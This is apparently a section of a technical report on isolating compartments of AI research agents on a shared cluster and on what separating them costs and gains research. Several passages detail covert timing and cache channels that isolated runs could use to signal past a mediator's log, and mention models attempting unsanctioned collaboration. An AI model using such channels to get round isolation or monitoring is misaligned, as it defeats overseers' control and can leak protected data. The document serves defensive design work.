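Compartments can also take turns on the same machines. Each gets every processor for a fixed slot, which must run its full length even if the compartment has no work, because ending it early would reveal to the next compartment that the previous one was idle. One idle compartment therefore wastes 25% of the cluster, as before.

Taking turns can also leak information through the processor's cache, a problem that dedicated hosts avoid. A's data stays in the cache when its slot ends, and B could learn something about A from which of B's data A has pushed out. The operator can clear the cache at every switch, but the next compartment then has to refill it. Refilling a 32 MB cache at 20 GB per second takes 1.6 milliseconds, which is 16% of a 10-millisecond slot but only 1.6% of a 100-millisecond slot. With four compartments, though, the longer slots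 mean a run may have to wait 300 milliseconds for its next turn.

Wei-Ming Hu proposed lattice scheduling in 1992 to avoid some of this clearing, while working on a secure system for Digital Equipment's VAX computers. If the labels allow the next run to know everything the last one knew, leftover cache contents can do no harm. The scheduler therefore orders the slots so that, for as long as possible, each run is allowed to know at least as much as the one before it. It clears the cache only when the next run isn't allowed to receive what the last one left.

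Suppose four runs have the labels ∅, {A}, {D} and {A, D}. The scheduler can run ∅, then {A}, then {A, D} without clearing the cache. It clears the cache before {D} and again before returning to ∅, so each round takes two clearings instead of four. One would not be enough, because labels can only grow between clearings and neither {A} nor {D} contains the other.

Hu's method works best when labels are ranked, as in a military system with confidential, secret and top-secret work, where one clearing per round is enough. It saves no clearings between the four compartments on this cluster, because none of {A}, {B}, {D} and {G} is a subset of another, so every switch needs one. It also deals only with what one slot leaves for the next. Compartments running at the same time on different processors of the same machine can still slow one another down.

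### Partitioned caches

Many server processors can reserve part of their cache for each group of programs, which stops the groups from pushing out each other's data. If four compartments divide a 32 MB cache equally, each gets 8 MB. A program that constantly uses 20 MB of data would fit in the whole cache, but with an 8 MB share it has to fetch much of that data from slower memory, even when the other three compartments are idle. The programs also still compete for the connection to main memory, so partitioning the cache closes fewer timing channels than giving each compartment a dedicated host. Some Nvidia graphics cards provide stronger separation by dividing one card into parts with their own memory, cache and computing units, but a model then has to fit into one part.

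Separating prompt caches is much cheaper, because most of the saving from caching comes from a run reusing its own history, which a separate cache still allows. Agents depend heavily on caching because they resend their whole history to the model at every step. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who says that prompt caching makes such products feasible and that the team treats a low cache hit rate as an incident.

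Suppose all twelve agents start from the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, and each then takes 100 steps that add 1,000 tokens apiece. If nothing expires from the cache, the server has to process this many prompt tokens:

| Prompt cache | Tokens processed | Compared with one shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| One for all agents | 1.22 million | |
| One per compartment | 1.28 million | 5% more |
| One per run | 1.44 million | 18% more |
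| None | 84.6 million | 69 times as many |

A cache for each compartment costs 5% more in this example, so there is little reason for A and B to share one. Gu and colleagues recommend a cache for each user and expect it to keep many of the benefits of caching. They also mention delaying replies to cached prompts so that they take as long as replies to uncached ones. The server still saves the processing, but the agents lose the faster replies.

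Even with separate caches, if all twelve agents send requests to the same processors, a burst from A will slow B's replies. Only separate servers, or a fixed share of each server's time, would prevent this.

### Coarser clocks and added noise

The operator can also leave the hardware shared and make delays harder to measure. If a run can read the time only to the nearest 10 milliseconds, it can't detect a one-millisecond difference in a single operation, but it can repeat the operation a thousand times and detect the difference in the total. Coarse clocks therefore mostly slow a channel rather than close it, and they hinder agents whose research involves measuring how fast code runs.

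Random delays have a similar weakness. Suppose a signal adds 50 milliseconds to an operation whose duration is already normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. A receiver that judges from one measurement is wrong about 40% of the time. Adding enough random delay to double the standard deviation raises the error rate only to 45%. At ten measurements per second, the minimum time to leak a 128-bit key rises from about 7 minutes to 30. To get this modest gain, the operator has to delay every such operation by a few tenths of a second on average, including those in honest runs.

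Noise is more useful against accidental leaks than deliberate ones. B1 won't normally repeat a measurement hundreds of times unless it is looking for something, so slightly randomizing when jobs start may be enough to hide A's schedule from it. A few minutes of successful signalling would be enough to leak G's answers, so it seems worth setting aside a quarter of a small cluster as dedicated machines to protect them.

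Two runs that signal each other through timing never exchange a message, so a mediator's log won't record the signals. The plan to signal may still appear in the runs' written reasoning. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has added monitoring checks to spot models that try to collaborate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also has teams of its strongest models continually test whether they can communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

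## What separation costs research, and what it gains

Keeping compartments on separate machines can leave a quarter of the cluster idle when one compartment has no work. Separation also makes results wait for review and leads compartments to repeat discoveries that others have already made. Some knowledge is never combined because each compartment holds only part of it. The operator can calculate idle hardware and review time in advance, but needs experiments to estimate the losses from repeated discoveries and uncombined knowledge.

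Most of the time a review takes is spent waiting for the reviewer. Suppose D's reviewer works from nine to five on weekdays while the agents work around the clock. A request that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, mainly because of weekends. Reviewing during the same hours on weekends would cut the average to about 5 hours. An agent with other work can do it while waiting, so little computing time may be lost, but a project in which each result depends on the last one takes days longer.

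Suppose 40 ideas look worth testing and each of the four compartments picks ten at random. Together they run 40 experiments but test only about 27 different ideas, so about a third of the experiments are repeats. Compartments that could see one another's plans would cover all 40. Agents that run on the same model probably repeat more than this, because they tend to pick the same ideas. A repeat can still be useful, because a compartment that gets another's result without having seen it has replicated that result.

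### Experiments that vary sharing

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduces an internal preprint server where automated labs post papers for other labs to search. In each lab, a group of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini reads the literature, runs experiments and writes papers. The labs looked for prompting techniques that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, solve more of the 500 problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Without any such technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2%.

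A lab that could read its own earlier papers reached 78.2% after 40 papers. When Schmidgall and Moor took those papers away and left only the public literature, progress nearly stopped at 73 to 74% after about ten papers. Because the lab lost its own papers, this result is better evidence about memory than about separation.

Three labs were then allowed to read one another's papers as soon as they appeared. Their best technique reached 79.8%, but they used far more compute than the single lab, writing 120 papers for $279.60 while it wrote 40 for $92.00. Picking the best of 120 noisy scores instead of the best of 40 could alone add up to 0.8 points, half of their lead over the single lab's best score. The average per lab is a fairer comparison, and it was 78.7% for the three sharing labs and 77.4% for three other labs that worked alone, a gap of six or seven problems out of 500.

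Sharing saved time. The three labs reached 76.2% after seven papers, whereas the single lab needed 23. If seven is the number of papers per lab, the three had written about 21 in total, so sharing saved most of a day but very little computing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested separation more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make a small model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's false belief. The agents normally post every result, with its code, to a forum with a ranked leaderboard. With the forum, the best of the first 150 methods closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% without the forum.

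Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so this comparison holds training compute roughly equal, though not necessarily the number of tokens the agents used. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and they report that repeat runs differ by more than these gaps. In another version, agents that lost internet access but kept a literature review closed 29.4%. Losing internet access is unlikely to help, so a difference of six points in either direction can evidently arise by chance.

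Anthropic compared two ways of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. In the other, each agent searched an assigned part of the code alone. The forum group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the forum group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, and the forum group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

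*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with nine models from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Independent agents had no contact with each other, and the system simply joined their answers together. Decentralised agents debated, and centralised agents reported to a coordinator. The table compares each type of team's average success rate with that of a single agent.

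| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Communicating teams did better than independent ones on all five tasks. On a sixth task, operating a computer through text commands, independent agents scored 2% above a single agent and centralised teams scored 19% below it.

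The comparison puts independent agents at a greater disadvantage than a research cluster would. Nobody compared their answers or picked the best one, whereas on the cluster G scores every submission. Kim and colleagues also matched the maximum number of steps but not the tokens used. Independent teams used about 1.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, and decentralised and centralised teams used nearly four times as many. Even so, independent agents achieved about 70% of the centralised gain on financial analysis, where the work divides easily. In the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and more communication recovered only part of the loss.

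Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

The comparisons so far don't show how sharing affects a whole research community on a fixed budget. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites one test of this with 16 agents. A network with lead researchers, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents did on the same budget. Because the network added review and reputation as well as sharing, the improvement can't all be attributed to sharing.

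Sharing also has drawbacks, which grow with the size of the group. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications and used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the share of code changes that reached the common version fell as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had few conflicting changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

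### Facts that only one agent holds

None of these experiments isolates the cost of splitting up knowledge. Psychologists have studied that cost since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks. For example, four agents might have to choose between datasets X and Y. All four know the same three facts in favour of X, and each also knows one fact in favour of Y that the others don't. Each agent alone prefers X, by three facts to one, but their combined facts favour Y by four to three.

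*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes how to test language models in this way. The task should be one that a single agent solves when it has all the facts, but that agents with partial facts usually get wrong before they talk. If the group still fails after talking, the cause is how its members exchanged or used information, because each of them could have solved the task alone with all the facts.

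People often fail these tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups of language models show many of the same failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In Anthropic's four-agent test, only Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly.

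For most of these models, letting A and B talk would therefore recover little of what they lose by being separated. A single agent with all the facts does well on such tasks, so a better method is to have each compartment write down everything it found, including details that seem minor, and give all the reports to one fresh run at the end. G3 could do this for A and B.

Separating agents holds research back more when the agents are good at pooling facts. Mythos 5 is good at this, and the agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board got further together than one of them probably could have alone. If later models continue to improve at pooling facts, separation will further hold back work that depends on combining partial findings.

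### Why less communication can lead to better answers

Agents that share all their results can all make the same mistake. Suppose the four compartments are choosing between two methods, and each runs a small pilot study that favours the worse method 30% of the time. If each compartment follows its own pilot, all four abandon the better method less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If they pool their results, the larger sample favours the worse method only about 15% of the time. But when it does, all four abandon the better method, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct them. Pooling halves the average amount of work on the worse method, but makes it about 18 times as likely that all four abandon the better one.

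The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this effect in models he published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist keeps testing whichever of two options looks better, and learns from their own results and those of connected colleagues. Fully connected communities agreed sooner than sparsely connected ones but settled on the worse option more often. Zollman also found that stubborn initial beliefs can keep scientists testing different options even when everyone communicates.

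David Lazer and Allan Friedman found something similar in 2007. They simulated 100 agents looking for good solutions to a problem with many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change improves. Each agent copied a neighbour that was doing better, or tried a small change of its own if none was. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions than poorly connected groups.

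Later work narrowed these claims. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that sparse communication helps mainly when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, little data or two nearly equal options. On easier problems, full communication is about as reliable and faster. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for high scores. The well-connected groups did better, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman's simulations would predict.

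Part of the disagreement may come from how people copy. In simulations that Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic published in 2016, sparse networks did better when agents copied the best solution they could see, and dense networks did better when agents copied the most common one. A leaderboard with code attached, like the one in Chen and colleagues' study, makes the best solution easy to copy. By this reasoning, the forum could help early in a project and hurt later, but Chen and colleagues' single comparison, over 150 methods, can't settle that.

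Some automated searches keep populations apart on purpose. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model writes new versions of computer programs, and the system keeps those that score well. It divides the programs into populations called islands, and the model combines only programs from the same island. Every few hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. FunSearch produced new mathematical results, but those results don't show how much the islands contributed.

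In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's nine-agent study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues are sceptical of evolutionary search for research agents. Because it selects ideas only by score, it may drop a promising one after a failure that an agent could diagnose from the training logs and fix. Their objection is to selection by score, and an operator could keep populations apart without selecting that way. The objection also rests on development runs, and they didn't test it at full scale.

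The main experiment suggests that variety in research directions helps. In one team of nine, each agent started with a different direction, and in the other, no agent had an assigned direction. Both teams shared a forum. The team with different directions improved faster and finished with a better score, while the other soon concentrated on a few approaches.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar and found no benefit when the task was training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). They ran seven teams of each kind. Giving five agents five different human ideas increased variety at first, from 1.5 bits to 1.9, on a scale where 3 bits means equal use of eight families of methods. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and variety later fell to about 0.4 bits in every kind of team. Teams that received no human idea finished slightly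 ahead, but the difference was within the range of chance.

Wen and colleagues assigned their agents broad directions, while Chen and colleagues supplied specific ideas that the agents could abandon. Neither study kept its agents apart, so neither shows what would have happened if the variety had lasted. Variety may also matter less when a problem has one good family of methods that agents find quickly.

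Sharing results at intervals is a possible compromise. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested it in 2018 on people solving route-planning puzzles in groups of three. People who saw the others' solutions only occasionally did about as well on average as those who always saw them, and found the best solution about as often as those who worked alone. Asaria and colleagues apply the idea in Research City, where about ten thousand research agents present their results at periodic conferences, but they haven't yet compared this with other ways of organising the same agents.

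### How many independent estimates twelve agents provide

Variety also affects how much confidence agreement deserves. Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*, so the *n* agents are worth

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

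independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | Two agents are worth | Twelve agents are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, the twelve agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more copies can never raise that number above 2. Reducing ρ to 0.1 makes the same twelve equivalent to 5.7. The formula applies to the average of numerical estimates and is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts or for a search in which only the best result counts.

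A boundary between A and B lowers the correlation between the two groups but leaves the correlation within each group high. If the correlation is ρ₁ within each group of three and ρ₂ between the groups, the six agents are equivalent to 6/(1 + 2ρ₁ + 3ρ₂) independent agents. The correlations in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the arrangements compare.

| Arrangement of A and B | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Independent estimates |
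|---|---|---|---|
| All six share everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A boundary between A and B, same model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Six isolated agents, same model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A boundary between A and B, with different models and prompts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

With these numbers, giving compartments A and B different models and prompts is worth more than isolating all six agents, and the three agents in each compartment can still help one another.

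Copies of one model produce correlated outputs even if they never communicate. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of the 4,000 research ideas generated by a language model were not duplicates. In Anthropic's writing experiment, several agents in separate runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. Changing the model may help less than assumed in the table, because Asaria and colleagues also cite evidence that models from different families give similar answers.

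These are examples of similarity, but none measures ρ for research errors. An operator could measure it by giving isolated runs a set of past questions with known answers and correlating their errors across the questions. Repeating the test with different prompts and models would show which change reduces ρ the most.

A replication's independence also depends on how much of the original experiment it rebuilds. The labs in Research City studied whether growing a large language model from a smaller trained one takes less computing than training it from scratch. A lab that had taken no part in the early work rebuilt the whole training process, including the training text. It found an advantage more than twice as large as an earlier lab's, equivalent to about 30% less computing for the same quality. Other labs that never exchanged messages also tested the claim, and they didn't all agree.

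The disagreement is useful because a group using one shared training process might have reached a single answer and never learned that it depended on their setup. These papers have had no outside review, so the 30% figure is uncertain.

Research City also shows how easily replications can lose their independence. One agent listed the jobs running on the shared machines, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The labs had separate identities and projects but shared infrastructure.

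### Four sharing policies for the twelve agents

| Policy | Main gain | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Few repeats and no waiting | An early mistake can mislead everyone | Inside a compartment |
| Delayed sharing | Each compartment develops its own approach first | Repeats between exchanges | Exploration |
| Reviewed results only | Private or false results are less likely to spread | Reviewers' time and waiting | Restricted data |
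| Full separation | The most independence and secrecy | The most repeats, and idle machines | Replication until both groups submit, and scoring |

Suppose that A and B finish their replications and the operator asks them to look for a better method. For this exploration, full sharing within each compartment and delayed sharing between compartments seems best. Experiments have found small gains from sharing among agents and a benefit from intermittent sharing among people. The claim that agents would also benefit from intermittent sharing is an inference.

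The right interval between exchanges is also a guess. In Chen and colleagues' study, the extra variety lasted about 20 methods. At a pace of 150 methods in 48 hours, five agents would get through that many in roughly six hours, so a daily exchange would give each compartment time to pursue its own idea past that point. If early results are reliable and the problem is easy to score, the operator can share them sooner because the agents are less likely to all follow a false lead.

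Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that agents used one another's findings best when the system copied every finding into each agent's sandbox. Searching a remote database worked less well, because the agents found only what they thought to look for. A read-only copy also suits delayed sharing because searching it leaves no record on a shared server.

Full separation hinders A and B little while they replicate the experiment, because they are meant to repeat the same work. However, nobody has measured how much a boundary reduces the correlation between two replications. If A reports a fault in the common dataset, the operator should correct it for both agents, or their results may differ for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

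Delaying D's results doesn't replace reviewing them, because the patients' records will still be private next month. Review can also catch false results, but only if reviewers check for more than patients' details. Schmidgall and Moor found that some of their labs' papers reported results that didn't match the experiments, so people had to verify the code and output behind each accuracy figure. The released results should include failures so that other compartments don't spend time repeating them, though no one has measured how much time this would save.

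Restricting G to its fixed forms deprives the other compartments of little knowledge, because its answers are useful to them only for raising their scores. The main drawback is idle hardware. After the last submission, the operator can release the answers and explain the scoring if nobody will use the questions again. The argument for this policy is based on a calculation of how much information the forms can carry, and no experiment has compared scoring groups with different amounts of contact.
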